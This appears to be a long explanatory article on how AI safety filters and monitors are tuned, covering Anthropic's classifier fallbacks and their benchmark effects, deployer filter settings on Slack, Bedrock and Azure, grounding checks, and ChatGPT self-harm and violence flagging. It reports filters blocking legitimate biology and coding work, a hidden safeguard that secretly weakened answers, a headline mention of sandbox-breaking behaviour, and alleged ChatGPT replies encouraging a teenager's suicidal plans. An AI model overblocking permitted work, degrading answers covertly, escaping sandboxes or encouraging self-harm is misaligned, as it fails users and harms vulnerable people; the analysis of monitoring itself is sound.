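Anthropic reported that the rewrite cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still caught everything it was meant to catch, the launch classifier's precision on biology was at most about 15% by the August rules, meaning that at least 85% of its fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months after launch.

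In August, the 85% figure covered all biology fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, it refers to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the September definition, the cut in total fallbacks could be smaller, because researchers' requests would still fall back.

Anthropic claimed that Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, and that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had classed as ambiguous and deliberately blocked in June. It still can't write exploits for them, and penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences) still falls back to the weaker model. A monitor can produce fewer wrong flags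 because it is more accurate or because the operator permits more, and the 60% figure combines both effects. The baseline may also include the extra flags that the July classifier introduced.

Anthropic narrowed the filters again with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company's early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If these two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

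| 2026 | Change | Anthropic's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Launch of Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
| June | Hidden limit on help with AI development | About 0.03% | Traffic affected by this safeguard alone |
| July | New cybersecurity classifier | None given | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| August | Rewritten biology classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in tests |
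| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | Blocks in early testing, compared with Fable 5.1 |

Every figure in the table comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'* reported the September claims without testing them. The figures can't be combined into a current rate. Together, the August and November reductions would leave biology blocks at about 9% of their original level, but Anthropic never published that level, and the tests may have covered different kinds of requests.

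### What a benchmark score describes

Independent testers provide better evidence of the filters' drawbacks, because they ran Fable on fixed sets of questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collects results for the version Anthropic launched in June.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, Fable scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

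If both scores come from the same set of answers, they show how many questions each model answered correctly. Fable itself answered 55.56% correctly. Opus correctly answered another 37.62%, all of them questions that the monitors had blocked, which brought the total to 93.18%. The monitors therefore blocked at least 37.62% of the questions and at most 44.44%, the share that Fable didn't answer correctly. Fable was right on at least 89% of the questions that reached it, and Opus gave about two fifths of all correct answers.

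Both scores therefore measure a system rather than Fable alone. The higher one covers Fable, its monitors and Opus, which is what users of Anthropic's apps get. The lower one covers Fable and its monitors, which is what developers got from the API if they didn't set up a fallback. Outside testers had no access to Mythos 5, the closest thing to Fable without filters. Anthropic can also change either score by adjusting a threshold, or the higher one by replacing the fallback model, without changing Fable.

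Averages over many subjects hide most of this. On the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in that company's index, mostly science questions, and still ranked first with the Opus answers included. The 8% is a share of test tasks, so it doesn't contradict the claim that under 5% of ordinary sessions included a fallback.

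Longer tasks add another problem because the model can change partway through. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs that AI agents carry out alone, the monitors intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without Opus 4.8, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When Opus took over some or all of the work, the pass rate was 17.6%. Fable's combined score was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A 17.6% pass rate on 35% of tasks would give a combined score of about 21.0%, so the evaluators may have counted interventions differently in the two calculations. The tasks that triggered the monitors may also have been harder or easier than the rest, so the drop to 17.6% doesn't measure the effect of the switch alone.

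Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with work that Opus did.

Anthropic's own tables have a similar problem, because they don't treat blocked tasks consistently. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the filters on and let an Opus model finish most of the blocked tasks, but on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it gave blocked tasks a score of zero. The row for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, comes close to isolating the effect of the filters because it includes both versions of the same model. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Some of that gap may be chance, but it suggests that the filters lower the score by about five points on work that most users would consider ordinary programming.

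### How many harmful requests get through

An operator can cut flags by 85% by improving the classifier, or by raising the threshold and missing more violations. Anthropic says its biology classifier now better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it checked that the new version would still generally trigger on dangerous content. The claim is credible because retraining with more examples of permitted content improved Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. But the announcements from June to September include no false negative rate for the filters on real traffic, before or after any of the changes. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security reports only the company's statement that the safeguards are as robust as before.

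Anthropic has published the results of test attacks. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Another outside group sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. These results suggest the filters are hard to break, at least for attackers with limited time. They don't include the share of real violations that the filters miss, or even a count of failures per million queries like the one Anthropic published for its weapons classifiers.

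One detection rate is public, but it is for a different monitor, which flags conversations for later review and doesn't block them. After each answer, Claude writes a short assessment, hidden from the user, of whether the conversation involved potential harm. On Fable 5, this system found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. The comparison leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed, so the true share caught could be lower than 78%.

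### Releasing early or waiting for better filters

The best argument for Anthropic's choice is that users would otherwise have had no Fable for weeks or months, the delay the company estimates more precise filters would have required. Most users never triggered the filters, and those who did usually got the model they would have been using anyway. A biologist with access to Fable and Opus 4.8 is no worse off than one with Opus 4.8 alone. If the danger is as serious as Anthropic believes, a few months of fallbacks on harmless questions is a minor drawback, and the company did narrow the filters quickly.

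This argument assumes that a fallback does no harm beyond the missed improvement. That is nearly true for quick questions in an app, but less true for a long task that changes models halfway, or for a developer whose product suddenly receives no answer. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its monitors block before Fable writes anything, including those about biology, to make coordinated attacks more expensive. It says that false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges, but customers still pay for requests that are wrongly blocked. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

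The filters also most restrict people who could put the model to especially good use. Anthropic says AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, yet it keeps professional researchers in those fields from using its best public model. More careful tuning can't remove this conflict, because a vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may need the same answer, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't tell them apart.

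Anthropic addresses this by checking the person as well as the request. Its verification programmes for security and life-science professionals give approved applicants access to Mythos with fewer restrictions. Under the cost rule, vetting justifies a higher threshold because it lowers the base rate of violations among the people sending these requests. Professionals have to apply, but fewer of their legitimate questions are then blocked. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, so a qualified researcher elsewhere still had to work with the fallback model.

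The visible filters were defensible as a temporary measure because the alternative was to release nothing. The hidden safeguard was much harder to defend because it weakened Fable's answers secretly. Users couldn't decide whether a weakened answer was good enough, as they could when an answer was labelled as coming from Opus.

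## Workplace and customer-service assistants: settings the deployer controls

Anthropic set Fable's filters for all its customers. A deployer, an organisation that builds an assistant on someone else's model, can often adjust the assistant's filters within the range the provider offers. The workplace messaging service Slack has one of the simplest versions of this arrangement.

### Slack's three settings

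Slack's AI features answer employees' questions, search their messages and build automated workflows. Workspace owners and administrators can choose one of three settings for the content safety filters on these features.

| Setting | What the filters are meant to block |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Everything under Default, plus profiling of particular employees, for example by performance or protected characteristics |
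| Default | Attempts to override the assistant's instructions, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity |
| None | Nothing |

Several other protections stay on at the None setting. Slack applies thresholds against hallucinations (statements that a model invents), puts safety instructions in the prompt, filters out phishing links and checks the format of the output. It also defends against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the assistant reads. The underlying model still has its own safety training.

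Slack's three settings determine which subjects are filtered. Moving from Default to Maximum adds employee profiling to those subjects, but Slack doesn't describe the change as making the hate speech filter stricter.

Slack lets administrators loosen its filters because the filters can block legitimate work, such as questions about company policy or searches for security information. A personnel officer investigating a harassment complaint may need to search for the exact insults used. But the setting applies to the whole workspace or organisation, so an administrator who selects None to help that officer removes the filters for everyone.

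### Two meanings of "high"

Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure, which rent out models and monitors, offer finer control. A deployer can set a separate level for each category of harm, and different levels for users' prompts and the model's answers. Both services call the levels low, medium and high, but the words mean different things in each service.

Bedrock's filter levels depend on the classifier's confidence that a text is harmful (AWS, *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*), while Azure's depend on the severity of the harm (Microsoft, *Configure content filters*).

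| Setting | Bedrock blocks content rated harmful with | Azure blocks content with |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High confidence | Low, medium or high severity |
| Medium | Medium or high confidence | Medium or high severity |
| High | Low, medium or high confidence | High severity only |

"High" is therefore the strictest setting on Bedrock and the most lenient on Azure, short of turning the filter off. Microsoft's documentation is wrong about this in places. In its guide to severity levels, Microsoft labels High the "most restrictive" setting, although the same row describes it as flagging only the most severe content. In its setup guide, Microsoft advises deployers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, which would give them the loosest filter.

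The two scales can also rate the same sentence differently. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, so it passes Azure's default filter, which blocks medium and high. Bedrock's classifier would probably label the sentence an insult with high confidence, and so block it at every setting except None. A veiled threat might rate high on severity but low on confidence.

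The strictest Azure filter setting can block messages from people who need help. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who is struggling after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting lets this message through to the assistant, but the strictest setting blocks it, and the deployer then has to make sure the person gets a more useful response than an error message.

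Bedrock's console defaults to Medium for the five harm categories (hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct) and High for prompt attacks, according to *Policy*, a reference page from Turbot, which sells cloud-management software. Deployers can also detect harmful content without blocking it, as AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes. They can use this option for a trial run like Anthropic's shadow deployment.

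Azure lets an application specify a different filter configuration for each request. A company could therefore use a looser filter for trained HR staff than for its public chat, and avoid the choice that Slack's administrators face.

### Checking an answer against the company's documents

Hate and violence filters do not detect a polite but false statement about refunds. Customer-service assistants commonly retrieve relevant company documents and have a model answer from them. A grounding check then compares the answer with those documents.

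AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a grounding score, which measures whether the source supports the answer, and a relevance score, which measures whether the answer addresses the question. Suppose the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" should get a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is true but should get a low relevance score.

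Unlike in the earlier cases, a high score is good here, so the service blocks answers that score below the threshold. Deployers can set each threshold from 0 to 0.99. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational assistants on the newer Standard version of the check. The AWS tutorial *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* uses 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance, and notes that financial services may need a high threshold.

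Suppose a shop's policy reads, "Customers can return unused items within 30 days for a full refund." A customer who bought shoes two weeks ago asks whether they can return them. The table gives invented grounding scores for three possible answers, all relevant.

| Answer | Grounding score | Lenient threshold, 0.7 | Strict threshold, 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. You can return unused items within 30 days for a full refund." | 0.95 | Shown | Shown |
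| "Yes, no problem! You have about 16 days left to return them unused." | 0.74 | Shown | Blocked |
| "Yes. You can return unused items within 30 days for a full refund, and we'll pay the postage." | 0.80 | Shown | Blocked |

The third answer contains a promise the policy doesn't support. The lenient threshold lets it through, while the strict one blocks it along with the correct information about the 30 days. The strict threshold also blocks the second answer, which is true and more helpful than the first.

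No threshold can block the third answer and show the second, because the second has the lower score. Bedrock's older Classic version could easily produce scores like these, because it lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard version is meant to handle both better. Since the two versions can score the same answer differently, AWS tells deployers to retest their thresholds before switching.

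The right threshold depends on how much a false promise costs the shop. Suppose that raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 blocks 13 more false promises and 90 more correct answers a day, and that staff handle each blocked question at a cost of $5. The stricter setting costs an extra $515 a day, or about $40 for each false promise it stops. The shop should therefore keep the threshold at 0.7 if the promises are about $8 postage, but raise it to 0.85 if they are about airline tickets worth hundreds of dollars.

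Azure's check, described in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, returns a yes-or-no result, so the deployer has no score to compare with a threshold. An optional feature can correct the answer instead of blocking it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a support chatbot gives an interest rate of 5%, and the feature changes it to the 4.5% in the source. Microsoft's examples all replace a wrong detail with the right one, but the shop's policy has no sentence about postage, so the feature would have to delete the promise.

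Deployers should test either check on their own assistant's mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors, though not Amazon's or Microsoft's. The detectors did much worse on errors that models made naturally than on artificial ones. Their F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the context exceeded 5,000 characters. Bedrock accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text, so deployers have some reason to supply only the relevant passages.

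### Air Canada's responsibility for its chatbot

A company may have to pay for its chatbot's false promise even if its website gives the correct policy elsewhere. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided such a claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip.

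Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish that a language model invented the promise. A small-claims ruling has little force elsewhere, but its reasoning matters to deployers because Rivers found that the airline had failed to take *reasonable care* to make the chatbot accurate. A grounding check might help a company show such care, but Rivers didn't specify how much checking would be enough.

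### DoorDash's two checks

The delivery company DoorDash uses a grounding check in its support chatbot for delivery workers, whom it calls Dashers. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 17 September 2024) reported that the chatbot was helping thousands of Dashers a day. The chatbot summarises the worker's problem, finds similar past cases and writes an answer from the help articles that resolved them.

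DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated monitor on every answer, but it was too slow and expensive, so the engineers replaced it with a two-stage check. The first stage is cheap and uses a sliding window to measure how closely the answer resembles each passage in the help articles. If the match is too weak, a language model reads the answer, the articles and the conversation, and judges whether the answer is grounded, coherent and within company policy. If the answer fails, the system can try again or pass the worker to a human agent. DoorDash moderates chat messages with a similar two-layer design. The first layer responds in under 300 milliseconds, and the second can take three seconds (InfoQ, 2026).

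As in Anthropic's cascade, the second check can't catch a wrong answer that the first one clears. An answer can resemble an article without being true to it. If an article tells workers that DoorDash will *not* refund parking fines, an answer that drops the "not" would still resemble it closely.

Jia and colleagues report that the system cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. These are DoorDash's own figures, and the company gives no starting rate. If one answer in ten was wrong before, one in a hundred still is. DoorDash also doesn't report how many good answers the monitor rejects, so it's unclear how much extra work the monitor creates for human agents.

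The company's next large improvement came from changing the chatbot itself. Warne, Gong and colleagues wrote in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (26 January 2026) that the chatbot had misread data and suggested policies that didn't exist in early launches. They thought it was receiving too many raw records, so they gave it a structured summary instead. To test each version, they had one language model play the customer and another judge the conversations, after checking the judge's verdicts against human ones.

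Hallucinations fell by 90% in the simulations, and Warne and colleagues say the result carried over to real use. This reduction is separate from the one in 2024 and has its own unpublished starting rate, so the two can't be combined into a 99% reduction. Unlike a stricter threshold, a better chatbot can make fewer false promises without blocking more correct answers.

### How often the products flag harmless prompts

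*No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, the April 2025 comparison that also timed several monitors, ran Bedrock's and Azure's filters on five sets of harmless prompts. It reports F1 scores. When every prompt is harmless, the share that a filter lets through is

r = F1 / (2 − F1)

which gives these approximate false positive rates:

| Harmless prompts | Azure | Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| PHTest (prompts that sound harmful) | 0% | 12% |
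| GuardrailsAI (a jailbreak set with the harmful prompts removed) | 32% | 62% |
| Arena (general requests) | 0% | 10% |
| Awesome ChatGPT Prompts | 1% | 94% |
| No Robots (general requests) | 0% | 4% |

Awesome ChatGPT Prompts is a public collection of prompts that tell a chatbot to play a role, such as a travel guide. Many jailbreaks also ask a model to play a role, so Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks is a likely cause of the 94%. A deployer whose staff write prompts like these could loosen that filter and leave the other filters unchanged.

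The test isn't fully independent, because the researchers who ran it work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing monitor and included it in the comparison. Both products may also have changed since the test.

Azure's low rates are less impressive given how few violations its filters caught in one test. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, ran 19 monitors on test cases they wrote from more than 150 real safety policies. In one set based on technology companies' personnel policies, Bedrock caught 43% of the violations and Azure caught 2.6%. In finance, Bedrock caught 53% and Azure caught 0%. Azure's four harm categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so it isn't surprising that they miss insider trading. A bank that relied on them would have almost no protection against the violations in this test, whichever severity level it chose.

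### Who should choose the threshold

The argument for letting deployers choose filter settings is that they know who uses the assistant and the consequences of each mistake. Victims of violence will often describe it to a support line, and a filter suited to a shop would block those messages. Default filters already cause such problems. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, told a customer that Azure's default filters can block legitimate text, especially if it contains personal or sensitive-looking information, and recommended a custom filter.

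Any Microsoft customer can raise the thresholds on the four harm categories to High, but they need approval to turn a filter off or make it report without blocking. Only "managed" customers can apply, and Microsoft isn't currently accepting new ones, so an organisation with a good reason to remove the filters may have no way to do so. Bedrock's content filters, by contrast, offer None as an ordinary setting.

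This kind of floor protects people from careless deployers. Employees and customers complain when a filter blocks their work, but nobody may notice a harmful answer that gets through, so a deployer who responds only to complaints will keep loosening the filters. A deployer's interests can also conflict with those of the people a filter protects. Slack's Maximum setting is meant to stop the profiling of employees, but the employer's administrators decide whether to use it.

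Whether the deployer or the provider should set a threshold depends on who bears the harm of a missed violation. When a shop's chatbot wrongly promises free postage, the shop pays for the postage. It also pays the staff who answer questions the chatbot blocks, so it has good reason to balance the two. The provider knows much less about those costs. When an assistant gives someone instructions for suicide, the user and their family suffer most of the harm, so the deployer's savings from a looser filter are a poor guide to the right threshold. In such cases, the provider should set a minimum level of filtering that the deployer can't remove, and give organisations such as crisis services a workable way to apply for an exception.

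Microsoft's rules roughly follow this division. The minimum covers the four harm categories, while the groundedness check is off until the deployer turns it on. But any customer can also switch off the filter that detects jailbreaks, even though doing so may harm people outside the company.

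## ChatGPT and users at risk: what should happen after a flag

Blocking an answer prevents the harm when a support chatbot invents a refund, but it does not reduce the danger when a user tells ChatGPT that they want to die or to kill someone. Two cases involving ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, concern what should happen after a flag. In one, parents allege that the company's monitor flagged their son's messages hundreds of times before his suicide. In the other, OpenAI flagged and banned a future mass shooter's account eight months before the attack.

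### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly the previous September, first for schoolwork and later to talk about his distress. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal plans and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image the Raines' son sent, and flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the Raines, no safeguard ended a conversation, notified his parents or made ChatGPT redirect him to human help. They point out that ChatGPT does refuse requests for copyrighted text.

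On these figures, 23 messages would have triggered even a 90% threshold. If no score led to any action, as the Raines allege, a different threshold would have changed nothing.

The last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. ChatGPT's reply, as the Raines quote it, referred directly to his suicidal intent, so the conversation contained information that the image score lacked.

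The parents later added claims about ChatGPT's instructions in the *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse outright with one to let users "feel heard and understood" and never "change or quit the conversation". They also allege that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. These claims raised the accusation from "reckless indifference" to "intentional misconduct", according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*.

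OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer to the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it.

Both sides could be right about the interventions, because a chatbot can suggest a helpline 100 times while the service around it never stops a conversation or calls in a person. The Raines themselves quote some replies that recommended help. It is harder to decide whether those suggestions were enough, given what else ChatGPT allegedly wrote. The number of flags isn't enough to determine that or what caused his death.

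The case has not been decided. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the lawsuits over ChatGPT that one judge now handles together. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

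### Scoring one message or the whole conversation

A monitor that scores each message alone can miss a danger that builds up gradually. In the invented example below, the service acts on any single message that scores above 0.8. It also keeps a running total R for the conversation, in which older messages gradually count for less:

R_t = 0.8 × R_(t−1) + s_t

Here s_t is the score of message t. The service also acts when the total exceeds 1.4.

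| Message | What the user writes about | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardly sleeping for a month | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Feeling like a burden | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Being unable to imagine next year | 0.65 | 1.18 |
| 4 | Giving the dog to a sister | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| 5 | The sister being a better owner | 0.35 | 1.34 |
| 6 | Wanting help with a letter to their parents | 0.40 | **1.48** |

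No single message comes close to 0.8, but the total crosses the conversation limit at the sixth message. If the user had opened a new conversation after the third message, the total would have restarted from zero and reached only 0.87. The service would have missed the pattern unless it carried over information from the first conversation.

The running total creates new false alarms. A novelist who sends six messages about a grieving character, each scoring 0.40, reaches the same 1.48. Adding up scores can't distinguish the two users because the total doesn't capture what the messages mean together.

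The alternative is a monitor that evaluates each new message together with the earlier ones, as Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates an answer together with its question. It could give the fourth message a much higher score, because giving away a pet means something different after the third message. It could also detect that the novelist is discussing chapters. But it needs more computation, and it can make mistakes even with the full text, because some people in danger describe their own plans as fiction.

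Tests, like monitors, can miss problems that arise over long conversations. In their complaint, the Raines cite OpenAI's own results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The Raines attribute the drop to the longer conversations. Harder questions in the second test may explain some of it, but a perfect score on single prompts was clearly poor evidence about long conversations.

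### Changing the answer within the chat

The mildest responses to a flag stay inside the conversation. ChatGPT can show a crisis line number, leave dangerous details out of an answer or suggest contacting someone the user trusts. In September 2025 OpenAI also began routing some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)).

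This sends a distressed user to a model that OpenAI expects to respond more carefully, whereas Claude Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model. A wrong flag does the user little harm here, perhaps a slower or more cautious reply, so the threshold can be low. Showing a helpline number by mistake does even less harm, although someone who has seen it 20 times may stop reading it.

OpenAI has since tried to address danger that builds up over time. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation, so opening a new chat no longer removes all the context. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

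In May 2026, OpenAI published these results from its own tests, which imitate difficult high-risk conversations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement in safe responses | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell from the table how often ChatGPT still fails, but they can work out an upper limit on how well the earlier version did. If "50%" means that the rate of safe responses rose to 1.5 times the old rate, the old rate was at most 67%, because the new one can't exceed 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%. Either way, at least a third of the earlier responses to the difficult self-harm conversations fell short of what OpenAI intended. The earlier version may have done much better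 in ordinary conversations about distress.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Factual errors matter because they can affect later conversations. If the summary about the novelist leaves out that the character is fictional, ChatGPT may treat an innocent question as a warning sign. OpenAI reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the summaries. This is some evidence against widespread overreaction, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate for people who write about grief, illness or crime.

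### The Tumbler Ridge account

Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had detected her ChatGPT account in June 2025. The conversations described violent scenarios, and employees discussed whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026).

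Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but did not refer the user to the police, because it found no "credible and imminent planning".

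OpenAI's threshold for banning a user was lower than its threshold for referring one to the police. Breaking the rules against promoting or planning violence was enough for a ban. For a referral, OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio, the activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A higher threshold for referrals makes sense, since a mistaken one can send police to someone's home, which is more serious than losing an account. But the ban did nothing about a danger outside ChatGPT, and it stopped OpenAI from learning anything more from that account. After the police released the shooter's name, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed.

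OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. It can now refer users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they haven't discussed a target, means and timing in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban and periodic reviews of the automated thresholds.

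In an invented example of such a change, people planning an attack mention each of the three details with a probability of 60%, while people writing violent fiction mention each with a probability of 20%, all independently. A rule that requires all three details catches 22% of the planners and flags 0.8% of the writers. A rule that requires any two catches 65% of the planners and flags 10% of the writers. The looser rule catches three times as many planners but flags 13 times as many writers. Because writers vastly outnumber planners, nearly all the additional flags would be wrong. Human reviewers can remove some of them, but they have to read private conversations to do so.

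O'Leary dates some of these changes to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so at least some of the loosening probably came before the shooting. The new criteria can help with older cases only if someone reviews earlier flags against them. The Canadian government asked OpenAI for such a review, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

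OpenAI would now refer the account to the police, but a referral might not have prevented the attack. The police would have received it eight months before the attack, when the company had found no imminent plan. They might have watched her, offered help or closed the file.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned CityNews that stricter reporting would flag more innocent people. "Any kind of system like that is going to have false positives," he said. His examples were parents whom automated systems reported for photographing a child in the bath, and innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. He said a monitor for violence needs a threshold to separate role-play and fantasy from serious intent.

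Leyton-Brown said that a company can, in principle, monitor for dangerous conversations, but that society has a right to regulate how it does so. The loosened criteria support his point. OpenAI changed its view of the same account even though what the user had written had not changed, and the public had no say in either set of criteria.

Courts may also have to decide whether a chatbot company has any duty to warn. In a separate lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no such duty, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

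### Telling parents or the police

OpenAI has treated threats to others differently from threats to oneself. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a summary of other reporting, the company said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It also acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of the content it checked.

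OpenAI then added notifications for parents of teenagers. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that parents can't read their child's conversations by default, but may be notified in rare cases where the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called it potentially "reasonable" to alert authorities when minors express suicidal intent.

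The best argument for telling a parent is that a parent can sit with a child, call a doctor or take away something dangerous, while a chatbot can only write. Vidhya Ramalingam, who heads the violence-prevention company Moonshot, told SecurityBrief Asia that notifying a parent gives families a chance to step in early.

An alert only works if it reaches someone. The notifications in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, go to parents who have linked their accounts to their child's, according to *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Teenagers without a linked account don't get this protection, and the notifications may make things worse for those who fear a parent.

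In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death in April 2026, and that OpenAI did not alert them or the authorities (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). He died three weeks before OpenAI announced the safety summaries, so the case is not evidence about how well they work.

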